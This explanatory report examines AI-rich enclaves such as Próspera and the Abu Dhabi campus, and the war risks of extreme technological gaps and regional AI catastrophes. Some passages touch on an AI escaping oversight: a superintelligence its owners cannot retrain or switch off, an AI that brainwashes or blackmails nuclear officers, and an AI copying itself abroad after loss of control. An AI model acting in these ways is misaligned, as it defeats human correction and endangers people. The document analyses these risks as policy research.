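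In *The Network State* (2022), the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan describes a network state as a like-minded internet community that buys plots of land in several countries and eventually wins diplomatic recognition. The idea is still an aspiration. Srinivasan's Network School, which opened in Malaysia in 2024, operates from a hotel under Malaysian law.

| | Law | Land | Electricity | Security |
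|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special economic zone | National law, with exemptions on tax and customs | Leased or bought from the host | National grid | National police and army |
| Charter city | Its own commercial law and courts, usually with the host's criminal law | A site the host sets aside, ideally empty | National grid or a private plant | Its own police, with the host or a guarantor for defence |
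| Network state | The law of each host, until it wins recognition | Plots bought on the open market | Local suppliers | Each host's police and army |

All three leave defence to somebody else, which matters a great deal if they become rich.

### Why AI might suit enclaves

Foxconn's main factory in Shenzhen employed roughly 300,000 people in 2010. An AI data centre needs very few workers. The first gigawatt of the AI campus in Abu Dhabi will cost $30 billion, so if it employed 1,000 people, there would be $30 million of buildings and equipment per worker.

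Besides chips, a data centre mainly needs reliable power and predictable rules. A government can provide both at a single site with one power plant and one competent court. Providing them across a country is much harder, because a national grid and an honest judiciary can take generations to build.

The surrounding population could then lose its bargaining power. A government funded by payments from a data centre has less financial reason to keep its people healthy and educated than one funded by taxes on wages. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this "the intelligence curse" in a 2025 essay series, after the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens.

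The anthropologist James Ferguson described a similar pattern in *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005). He argued that foreign investment in Africa hops between secured sites and skips the land in between. His clearest example was Angola's offshore oil. Crews, equipment and even food could come from abroad, private guards protected the installations, and little of the money reached ordinary Angolans. Angola's oil output grew roughly fivefold between 1980 and 2000, during a civil war. Zambia's copper mines, by contrast, had earlier needed thousands of workers to live nearby, so the mining companies built houses, schools and hospitals for them.

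Angola's offshore oil industry is good evidence that a rich enclave can operate for decades beside poverty. But an AI enclave is easier to lose, because a cloud company can choose another country, while an oil company has to go where the oil is. Data centers in a desert are also much easier for a militia to reach than an offshore platform.

Today's data centres also depend on outsiders for income, because their owners sell AI to people elsewhere. An enclave with its own robot factories could make more of what it needs, but a small territory would probably still have to import copper, food or fuel. It could buy these from places other than its immediate neighbours.

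### What older zones did for their surroundings

Supporters of special economic zones usually cite Shenzhen first. It had about 300,000 people, many of them farmers, when China opened a zone there in 1980, and 17.6 million by the 2020 census. It is a poor guide to the average zone because it is next to Hong Kong and people chose it as the example after it had succeeded.

Studies of many Chinese zones are more informative. *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* (Simon Alder, Lin Shao and Fabrizio Zilibotti, 2016) compared cities that received a major zone with cities that did not yet have one, from 1988 to 2010. A zone was associated with about 20 percent more output. The result held in inland provinces, where officials had picked cities by administrative rank, which makes it less likely that zones simply went to cities that were going to boom anyway. Neighbouring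 cities tended to gain as well.

Jin Wang's *The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones* (2013), also on Chinese cities, found that zones raised wages by about 8 percent and the cost of living by about 5 percent, so workers gained slightly. Later zones brought smaller benefits and did more to draw companies away from other places, as one would expect if early zones benefit partly from being rare.

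Outside China the record is weaker. Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong (2019), in *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries*, studied 346 zones in 22 countries. They used satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as an area gets richer, because few zones publish output figures. On average, the zones grew no faster than the countries around them, and early growth was hard to sustain. In a companion paper, Frick and Rodríguez-Pose found that zones raised economic activity nearby, but the effect faded quickly with distance and was gone by about 50 kilometres.

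So the typical zone has not become an enclave in the sense of a place far richer than its host. AI could change that, since a zone full of machines that do research or run companies could grow much faster than one full of sewing workshops. It could also weaken the spillovers. People around Shenzhen gained because factories hired them, bought parts from local workshops and taught managers who later started rival firms. A data centre buys electricity and hires guards and technicians. (Its success wouldn't even show up properly in night-time light, because a building full of chips can produce a great deal while staying dark.)

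### Próspera and the host that changed its mind

Próspera, a charter city on the Honduran island of Roatán, has attracted more biotech and cryptocurrency ventures than AI ones, but it is the best current test of whether an enclave can keep its legal privileges when the host government opposes it.

Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a sharply critical account from a left-wing Spanish site, traces the scheme to 2011, when the Honduran Congress changed the constitution to allow charter cities of the kind Romer proposed. The Supreme Court struck the plan down in October 2012. Two months later Congress removed four of the judges who had opposed it, and in 2013 it passed much the same plan as the Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). Investors could run their own courts, taxes, customs and police. Romer had already left, complaining that the government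 was hiding a deal with investors from the body meant to oversee it. The first zone, Próspera, took almost seven more years to open, with backing from Silicon Valley venture funds.

In April 2022 a new Congress voted unanimously to repeal the ZEDE law. Próspera's developer, an American company, responded with a claim against Honduras under a trade treaty. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) puts the claim at $10.7 billion, more than a quarter of Honduras's annual GDP.

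The Supreme Court went further than Congress in September 2024, when a majority of the judges ruled that the ZEDE regime had been unconstitutional from the day it began, as Sarmiento reported in *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (2026). Under Honduran law, the zones therefore never had valid powers. Honduras had withdrawn from the World Bank's arbitration centre, where the claim was pending, but leaving doesn't cancel a country's earlier consent to arbitration. Honduras rejoined on 16 August 2026 after almost two years, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026).

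Próspera kept operating anyway. El Mostrador reported in June 2026 that Próspera was strengthening its hold on the island, and in September Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor. Within days the state's attorney general had filed a criminal complaint against Próspera executives for treason and usurping public functions (Quintero, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, 2026). Próspera then proposed talks (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). For now the zones "remain legally void" (Cruz, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, 2026).

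Próspera, a small enclave, has outlived its legal basis by several years. The treaty claim is probably one reason, since it makes a forced closure look expensive. But arbitration protects the investors' money much better than it protects the city. Even if a tribunal awards Próspera's owners billions and courts abroad enforce the award, the owners could still lose the city, because nobody can make the Honduran Congress restore the law.

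Romer's foreign guarantor was supposed to solve this problem. It might work against a weak host, but it has not worked against a strong one. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong's way of life would stay unchanged for fifty years after the 1997 handover. Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in 2020, and Britain could do little except protest and offer visas.

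People connected with Próspera have since lobbied for similar zones in the United States, where Donald Trump proposed in 2023 to build up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy took a more concrete step by choosing four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres and power plants. These sites are government land leased under ordinary American law, so they share little with a charter city except faster permits.

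### Taxing or seizing a data centre

A host may prefer to keep an enclave and take more of its income. In the 1970s the economist Raymond Vernon described how this happened to mining and oil companies, and called it the obsolescing bargain. Before a company builds, hosts compete for it by offering generous terms. Once the mine is dug, the company can't take it away, so the host can raise taxes or nationalise the operation, as many oil-producing countries did.

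A data centre is less worth seizing than an oil field. Suppose $20 billion of a $30 billion site is hardware that lasts five years. The hardware loses about $4 billion in value a year, so a government that seized the site after three years would get about $8 billion of ageing machines. It might find nobody willing to sell it replacements. The developer could also withhold its models, without which the chips are much less useful.

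Raising the price of electricity or water a little every year is safer for the host than seizing the enclave, and the owners will pay as long as moving would cost more. They will also plan for these increases by demanding better terms at the start, or by letting the old chips wear out and installing the next ones somewhere else. Seizure would become more tempting if an enclave contained robots and factories able to build their own replacements, because it would then keep producing after the host took over.

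### The Abu Dhabi campus under fire

A change of law is a small worry for the AI campus planned in Abu Dhabi, because the host's rulers back it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a five-gigawatt campus, the largest such project outside the United States, to be built by a consortium under the Emirati company G42. The UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president, controls G42. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that at full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The campus is an enclave of infrastructure inside a rich country and doesn't govern itself.

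According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, by December 2026 builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and engineers were starting to test them. Those 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the planned total.

The danger to AI-rich enclaves comes from outside them. In September 2026, six months after wartime Iranian strikes on its data centres, Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Its Bahrain region is effectively offline, and customers who kept data only at the lost sites will not get it back (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

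Most of Amazon's customers in the UAE recovered by moving their work to other regions. Moving work this way helps AI users, but the host is still left with the damaged buildings.

In April Iran's armed forces also released a video threatening the Abu Dhabi campus, with a map of its supposed location. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, found that the real site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been a target in the war. Protection by a great power can therefore make an enclave a more attractive target.

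Reuters's sources say officials now expect to replace most of the single 26-square-kilometre campus with a network of sites around the country. They are considering underground halls, rooms inside mountains for military data, blast-resistant concrete, jammers and missile interceptors. G42 says work is going as planned and the details are under continuous review. Reuters couldn't establish what the changes would cost. Dispersing the campus would also partly defeat the purpose of an enclave, which is to put everything valuable on one convenient site.

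Outsiders can also harm an enclave without attacking its buildings. The UAE got access to Nvidia's chips by agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, so a future US government could stop the campus from growing by blocking further chip sales. Cables are another weak point. In September 2025, damage to undersea cables near Jeddah, probably caused by a ship's anchor rather than an attack, slowed internet traffic across the Gulf and South Asia.

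An enclave with advanced AI might defend itself better than Amazon did, for example with cheap autonomous interceptors. Its attackers may also have better drones. It is hard to say which side gains more, but a small territory has the lasting disadvantage that it can't retreat.

### Migrants at the fence

If incomes inside an enclave are many times those outside, people will want to get in. For decades a fence about 85 kilometres long separated Shenzhen's special economic zone from the rest of the mainland, and Chinese citizens needed a permit to cross it. But the factories needed workers, millions of people came, and officials gradually stopped checking permits. The government formally abolished the boundary in 2018.

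Roughly nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, who may work there but can rarely become citizens. The wages they send home spread some of the wealth, but the largest benefits stay with a small group of nationals. Both Shenzhen and the UAE let people in because they needed labour, a reason an automated enclave would not have.

An enclave could try to keep people out. Ceuta, a Spanish city on the Moroccan coast, has done this with high fences for decades and has belonged to Spain for more than three centuries. In May 2021, about 8,000 people entered in two days after Moroccan guards relaxed their controls during a diplomatic quarrel. Spain sent in soldiers and returned most of those who had entered. Ceuta's border evidently works best when Morocco, the poorer neighbour, polices it, and Morocco expects something in return.

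Ceuta also has the backing of Spain, a country of nearly fifty million people. An independent enclave of 50,000 would have to pay its neighbours, rely on a protector or use its own machines against people at the fence. Cheap surveillance and robot patrols could make the last option practical, which would be more a moral problem for the enclave than a threat to its survival.

### Do enclaves spread reform or drain the state?

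Supporters of charter cities see them as a way to try out rules that a whole country would never accept at once. Other places can copy the experiments that work, and the damage from those that fail stays small. Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a plot of land in December 1987, when China's constitution still banned such sales. The national government amended the constitution four months later, and land sales spread across the country. Supporters also value exit, the freedom to leave a place whose rules one dislikes. A poor family may have little hope of fixing its national government but could move to a better-run city if there were one.

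*Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023), by the historian Quinn Slobodian, argues that zones let wealthy people escape taxes, labour laws and elections without leaving the world economy, and that some of their promoters want this because they see democracy as an obstacle. Critics can point to Próspera, where the developer appoints four of the nine council members and can block important decisions because they need a two-thirds majority. Residents of the neighbouring village, Crawfish Rock, never chose to live beside the zone and have feared losing their land, though Próspera says it won't expropriate anybody.

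Supporters can reply that Honduras's own institutions have not been very accountable. The president who championed the ZEDEs later received a 45-year sentence in the United States for drug trafficking. But the same politicians wrote the zones' rules, which makes it harder to see the zones as a clean alternative.

The argument from exit is weaker for AI enclaves than for factory cities. A zone that depends on workers has to treat them tolerably or they will leave. If machines do the work, the owners lose little when people go and don't need to admit anyone new. The argument from experiment is weaker too. Shenzhen's reforms spread because the national government controlled the zone and wanted to copy what worked. The owners of an AI enclave might prefer to keep their advantage to themselves, and much of it would come from chips and models rather than laws.

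A zone's effect on public revenue depends on where its businesses come from. If a company that pays $10 million a year in tax moves into a zone and pays $2 million there, the host needs four foreign companies paying the same amount to make up the loss, assuming it keeps all the zone's taxes. Wang found that foreign investment in China's zones was not merely relocation, so such losses aren't inevitable. A data centre built for foreign customers would probably not have come without the zone, so the host loses little by taxing it lightly. The risk to revenue is greater if the rest of the economy then automates and moves its profits into the zone.

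Resource enclaves have sometimes funded development in the country around them. Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. Its government negotiated a half share in the company that mines its diamonds and spent much of the income on roads, schools and clinics. For three decades, its economy was among the fastest-growing in the world. Botswana could bargain because the diamonds were in its ground. A country that offers only cheap land and power has less bargaining power, and it has the most before construction begins, while investors still need its permission.

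## Would a world of extreme technological inequality be peaceful?

The risk of war could be highest while one region is pulling far ahead in AI, because its rivals may still be strong enough to stop it. Once the gap has settled, they may be too weak to try, although a settled gap has dangers of its own. Nobody has seen either situation with AI, so the evidence comes from bargaining models, expert judgement, policy exercises and wars fought with older technology.

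### Why a weakening state might attack

War destroys things, so two states should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes don't. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to respect today's deal once it can demand more, because there is no world government to enforce the promise.

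Suppose two states are disputing a prize worth 100, and a war would do damage worth 10 to each of them. The weaker state has a 40 percent chance of winning today, so attacking now is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to it on average. If it waits, its rival's AI will cut that chance to 10 percent, and any later deal will give it only about 10 of the prize. The weaker state therefore does better by attacking now, with an expected 30 instead of about 10, even though it will probably lose the war.

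The rival could offer the weakening state 35 for ever, and both would be better off than if they fought. But once the rival has its AI, a war would be worth 90 − 10 = 80 to it, so it would have no reason to keep a deal that gave it less. The most it can credibly promise is therefore 20, which is less than the 30 the weakening state would get by fighting now. As Fearon points out, the weakening state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears invasion.

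*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general rule for cases like this, which is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one round to the next by more than a war would destroy. In the example, power shifts by 30 and a war destroys 20 in total. If the same shift took thirty years, power would move by only 1 a year, and the two states could keep adjusting their deal peacefully. The prospect of a more destructive war would also help keep the peace. If each side stood to lose 20, attacking would be worth only 20, and the rival could credibly promise 30. A sudden leap in AI is therefore much more dangerous than a slow divergence that ends with the same gap.

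Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia couldn't have credibly promised to leave the Balkans alone once it was stronger. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia, so Fearon thinks the fear made them more willing to risk a war but didn't cause one by itself.

The risk of war also depends on what rivals can see. Nuno Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises his research with Alexandre Debs on states that gain power by investing in weapons. If rivals could observe such an investment perfectly, the state would not make it, because they would be ready to attack. War therefore requires some uncertainty about whether the state is investing. AI creates plenty of this uncertainty, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether its chips are being used to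 serve customers or design weapons.

Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make this better or worse. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far the others have got, so a fast and transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage points to the corners that companies and governments cut when they hurry. Powell's rule supports Brundage, unless the transparency is very good.

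### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to use the threat of attack to create stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States are supposed to refrain from seeking superintelligence for themselves alone because they expect rivals to disable any such project.

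*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes a plan in which states sabotage a rival's AI projects, mainly if the rival starts running AI research without people, which might let it leap ahead. The sabotage would become increasingly severe, and states would discuss their thresholds with one another and eventually agree to inspections of data centres. Frontier AI is an easy target for now, since its data centres are huge and hot and most laboratories have poor security. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the plan to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, because in both cases the damage comes before the rival has the weapon.

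Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or its rivals sabotage it. If sabotage failed one time in five, racing would still offer a 20 percent chance of success, while stopping would offer none. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined racer would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer research methods. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage can slow a rival, but a weaker argument that the threat of it deters one. Rivals would probably also have to offer a state something, such as a share in the results, to make it stop.

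Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney instead question whether either the United States or China could leap so far ahead when they are only months apart. The sabotage plan therefore makes sense only if such a leap is possible but slow enough for a rival to react.

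A state might also bomb a data centre because its spies misjudged what was inside. Hendrycks and Khoja say any race to superintelligence carries this danger, whether or not anyone adopts their plan. They are right that states would consider sabotage anyway, but a public doctrine that treats it as legitimate self-defence could make leaders more willing to act on a bad guess.

The alternatives rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on withstanding whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival produces. Restraint is hard to start, however. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game and finds that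 players who meet only once end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would produce the most growth. Cooperation becomes more attractive when the model includes dangers that both sides share, such as losing control of the AI.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

A preventive attack is one that a state launches now to avoid being weaker later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND study, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war over AGI is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

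The second finding is consistent with the commitment problem, because a monopolist that expects others to catch up is also about to lose power. It would have better weapons than its followers too, so it would lose less in a war. The diffusion of AI is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a fading lead gives the leader a reason to attack early, just as a lead that grows by itself gives the followers one.

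A more pessimistic essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's theory and argues that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. There are no past cases on which to base either assessment, so the difference between "low" and "significant" is mostly a matter of judgement.

Leaders' beliefs about AI could matter as much for peace as AI itself. The RAND study *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants had to advise the US government after the development of an AGI. Those who thought the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the study that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing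 to attack, but that keeping them ignorant isn't safe either.

### After the gap has settled

If the leading bloc won the race without a war and came to produce 99 percent of the world's output, no coalition could match it. Everyone would know who would win a war, so nobody would have much reason to start one. The political scientist William Wohlforth made a similar argument about American power in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). A unipolar world has only one great power, and Wohlforth thought the American lead was large enough to discourage the rivalry that leads to great-power wars.

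Such a leader could also afford to double everyone else's income, which would cost it about 1 percent of its output. But it could stop giving at any time, and the recipients could do nothing about it.

Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) disputes the idea that unipolarity is peaceful. The United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. Monteiro's explanation is that small states on bad terms with the only great power have no other great power to protect them, so they seek weapons that would deter it, above all nuclear ones. The great power may attack before they succeed, which is another, smaller-scale case of the commitment problem.

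Powell describes another route to war, which applies even better to a settled technological gap. A state has to spend money every year to deter a hostile neighbour, and a war that removes the threat for good may cost less. If deterrence cost 3 a year and a war cost 20, the war would be cheaper than deterrence after seven years. Advanced weapons would make such a war even cheaper for the leading state, so even a hopelessly weak state would have little protection if the leader found it troublesome.

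Weaker states could unite, but that takes time. The first five European coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France lost before the sixth captured Paris in 1814. If the leading region has 40 percent of world output, the others together still produce more. By the time it has 99 percent, uniting is too late, which gives weaker states another reason to act while the gap is opening.

Very weak groups might still do great damage. Fearon, who wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI's worst effect on security may be to help individuals and small groups obtain biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or spread distrust through propaganda. A transformed region would have better vaccines and detectors than anybody else. It might also decide that the only way to be safe is to watch everyone, including people in countries that never agreed to be watched.

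Most of the violence would probably happen inside poor regions. Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that a country with $1,000 less income per person had, on average, about 41 percent higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a bypassed region whose income slowly rises could become calmer, while a harmed region could become more violent. Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues found that large income gaps between ethnic groups also make civil war more likely, so an AI boom that enriched only one group could be dangerous even if the whole country became richer.

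Most refugees from these wars would not reach the transformed region. Nearly three-quarters of today's refugees live in low- and middle-income countries, often next to the one they fled. A world like this could therefore seem peaceful to people in its richest parts.

### Conquistadors, the early atom bomb and guerrillas

European conquest is the most alarming precedent for large gaps in technology. Daniel Kokotajlo discussed three examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Between 1510 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz with a few thousand soldiers at most, and gained control of much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

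Kokotajlo concluded that a modest lead in technology and experience can be enough to take over a large region, partly because newcomers can exploit local quarrels. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' enemies fought beside Cortés. Smallpox also helped the Spaniards in the Americas, but no comparable epidemic helped Afonso.

These three men are all examples of success, though. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile held off Spain for more than two centuries. Afonso himself failed to take Aden, and Portuguese fleets captured ports rather than inland empires. The conquests show that a small, better-armed group can sometimes overthrow a large state quickly, but not how often this happens. The conquerors also wanted local people's labour, which a country with an automated economy would hardly need, though it might still want their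 land.

Later colonial battles show that who wins can depend heavily on whether weapons spread. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 men. Two years earlier, Ethiopia had defeated Italy at Adwa with imported rifles and artillery, as well as a much larger army.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 had a more peaceful outcome. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had a bomb. The United States did not attack, and got surprisingly little from its monopoly. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

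That is good evidence that a state can have a monopoly on a terrible new weapon without using it to dominate its main rival. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because American leaders didn't have a decisive strategic advantage and so never had to choose whether to use one. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in 1948, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack.

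Weaker sides have also won many wars. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examined conflicts since 1800 in which one side had far more soldiers and people. The stronger side won about 71 percent of them, but the weaker side's share of victories rose from 12 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55 percent between 1950 and 1998. Arreguín-Toft attributes these outcomes to strategy. The weaker side usually lost when both sides fought the same way, for example in open battle, but won 63 percent of the time when they fought differently, as guerrillas do against a conventional army.

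In most of these victories, the weaker side outlasted a foreign army until it went home. North Vietnam, for example, never threatened Washington. The figures measure soldiers and population, so they provide little direct evidence about technology, and AI could remove two advantages that guerrillas have had. Drones and cheap surveillance would make it harder for them to hide, and voters in the leading country may tolerate a long war if their side loses only machines. The leading country would still need a reason to stay, though. History suggests that a much weaker country can make itself not worth occupying, but that protection would fail against a leading country that wanted the land and didn't care about the people.

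### What could middle powers do?

Most countries will be neither the leader in AI nor its main rival. The stronger ones among them, the middle powers, have several options.

| Option | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance with the leader | Military protection and access to AI | The leader can change the terms |
| Supply-chain leverage | Something to withhold, such as Dutch lithography machines or Korean memory | The leader will try to build replacements |
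| Pooling money and compute | Shared models that no foreign government can switch off | Members may disagree, and the frontier keeps moving |
| Nuclear deterrence | Protection from invasion | It brings no income, and seeking a bomb can provoke an attack |

Forethought's 2026 proposal for middle powers combines the first two. It is meant for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States needs their help to stay ahead of China, so the proposal is that they insist in return on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. That might be enough to keep them prosperous if competition between AI companies left much of the profit to the factories and brands that use AI, most of which are outside the United States.

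Middle powers need a threat to back their demand, so the proposal is that they should be willing to side with China if Washington refuses them adequate access and Beijing offers it. This is the weakest part of the plan. Taiwan makes the most valuable chips, but it is the country least able to credibly threaten to join China. Japan and South Korea depend on American troops. Any country that did switch would replace one supplier that can cut it off with another, and Washington might punish it before it had finished switching. Middle powers would have a better chance as a group than alone, but each would be tempted to make a private deal.

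In the second stage, if the United States still seemed likely to dominate everyone, the middle powers would first ask for a pause in AI development. If they didn't get one, they would ask the United States to build its superintelligence to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. This is a clever response to the commitment problem, because the superintelligence would still refuse even if a future president wanted to break the agreement. The United States would give up little that it wants, since it has no plan to conquer countries like Britain.

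But the promise would be binding only if the American government could not retrain the AI, turn it off, build a stronger one or bomb the data centres that run it. That amounts to permanently handing military power to a machine, which American voters might reasonably think insane. It would also be very hard for foreign inspectors to check, because they would need to know who would win a fight between the AI and its owners, which is much harder than confirming how it was trained. A gradual transfer of control is more realistic, but middle powers would have to start asking for it while the United States still needs them.

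The proposal also assumes that a world with more independent powers is better. In such a world, one government would find it harder to abuse its position, but more governments could start a war or misuse advanced AI. The proposal offers little to Bolivia or Kenya, which have no chip factories to bargain with.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive superintelligence?

North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons deter other countries from invading. In the chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to change this. A state that can destroy a few of the AI leader's cities is dangerous to invade, however many drones the leader has.

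To escape that danger, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles all at once, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If a country has 200 warheads and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 percent. Even at 99.9 percent, the chance that at least one survives is nearly one in five. The defender can make the task harder with decoys, random movements and command systems cut off from outside networks. A missile shield could also fail, because states can deliver bombs in other ways. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

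Hendrycks and Khoja think sole possession of superintelligence might nevertheless undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon assumes that defenders will have time to adapt, but they might not if the leader made decades of progress in a year. Fearon also assumes that weapons fail independently, or nearly so, but one hidden flaw in a command system could disable a whole arsenal. And Fearon admits to having no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge. Still, the attacker would have to be almost certain that its plan would work, because it could lose several cities if it were wrong. Fearon's argument seems stronger than Hendrycks and Khoja's when the defender has a large, well-hidden arsenal.

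Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the others rely on an ally's or have no nuclear protection. An American guarantee would not help a country whose main fear was the United States. A country that tried to build its own bomb would be exposed to attack until it finished, as Israel showed when it destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Deterrence protects a state from invasion but does not make it rich. North Korea has nuclear weapons and is still one of the poorest countries in Asia.

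Even a sound deterrent could fail if its owner stopped trusting it. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI as well as what AI can do. A nuclear state that thought a rival was about to make its weapons useless would, like the weakening state in Fearon's model, have a reason to act before it was too late. It would have less reason to panic if it had submarines that rivals knew they could not find.

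## Could an AI catastrophe stay within one region?

A country that can deter an invasion may still be unable to keep out a virus, a faulty software update or a food shortage that began abroad. Whether an AI catastrophe would spread to such a country depends mostly on the kind of catastrophe. A catastrophe counts as contained if the worst of the harm stays where it began, even if other regions suffer a recession or shortages.

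No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so the evidence comes from computer failures, COVID-19 and models of nuclear war.

### What containment depends on

Some harms spread more slowly than others. A secret police force needs offices and prisons wherever it operates, while a virus can cross an ocean in a day and a piece of software can do so in under a second. To contain a harm, people have to notice it and close the border before it spreads, and it is easier to close a few airports than a thousand miles of land border. Even a closed border is little help if both sides share a weak point, such as the same software, because both can then fail at once.

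Suppose each exposure, such as an infected traveller or a corrupted file that crosses the border, has a 0.1 percent chance of starting the same harm on the other side. If exposures are independent, the chance that none of *n* exposures does so is 0.999^*n*. The table assumes 100 exposures a day until the border closes.

| Border closes after | Exposures | Chance of containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 90% |
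| 1 week | 700 | 50% |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 5% |
| 100 days | 10,000 | 0.005% |

A partial barrier also helps. If checks stopped nine in ten exposures, there would be only 1,000 exposures in 100 days, and the chance of containment would be 37 percent.

Computers with the same flaw don't fail independently. Ten thousand of them may be safe for years, until somebody finds the flaw and can attack them all.

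### Repression, war and broken infrastructure

The following judgements rest on how each kind of harm travels, and they are not statistical estimates.

| Catastrophe | Containable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled repression | Likely | It needs local police, courts and prisons |
| Regional war with autonomous weapons | Likely, if nuclear powers stay out | Weapons need bases, power and spare parts |
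| Collapse of one country's infrastructure | Likely | Most grids and hospitals are national |
| Cyberattack | Possibly | It depends on who uses the same software |
| Pandemic | Possibly, for places that close early | Most countries have too many crossings |
| Nuclear war | Hardly, if it is large | Soot spreads around the world |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Possibly for a weak system, hardly for a superintelligence | Software can copy itself abroad |

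A state can confine repression to one province. From 2017, China detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, where a police data system flagged people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity. Most people elsewhere in China lived under much lighter surveillance. A repressive state can threaten emigrants through their relatives, and other governments can buy similar tools, but those governments still have to choose to oppress their own people. Repression would be much harder to contain if the state practising it went on to dominate the world.

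The fighting in a regional war would probably also stay local, since a drone that crosses a border without orders soon runs out of power. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has been one of the largest drone wars so far, and nearly all the fighting has taken place in those two countries. The economic effects spread much further, and the United Nations' index of food prices reached a record in March 2022, a month after the invasion began. The worst danger is that a nuclear power joins the war, perhaps because autonomous weapons escalate a clash faster than leaders can talk.

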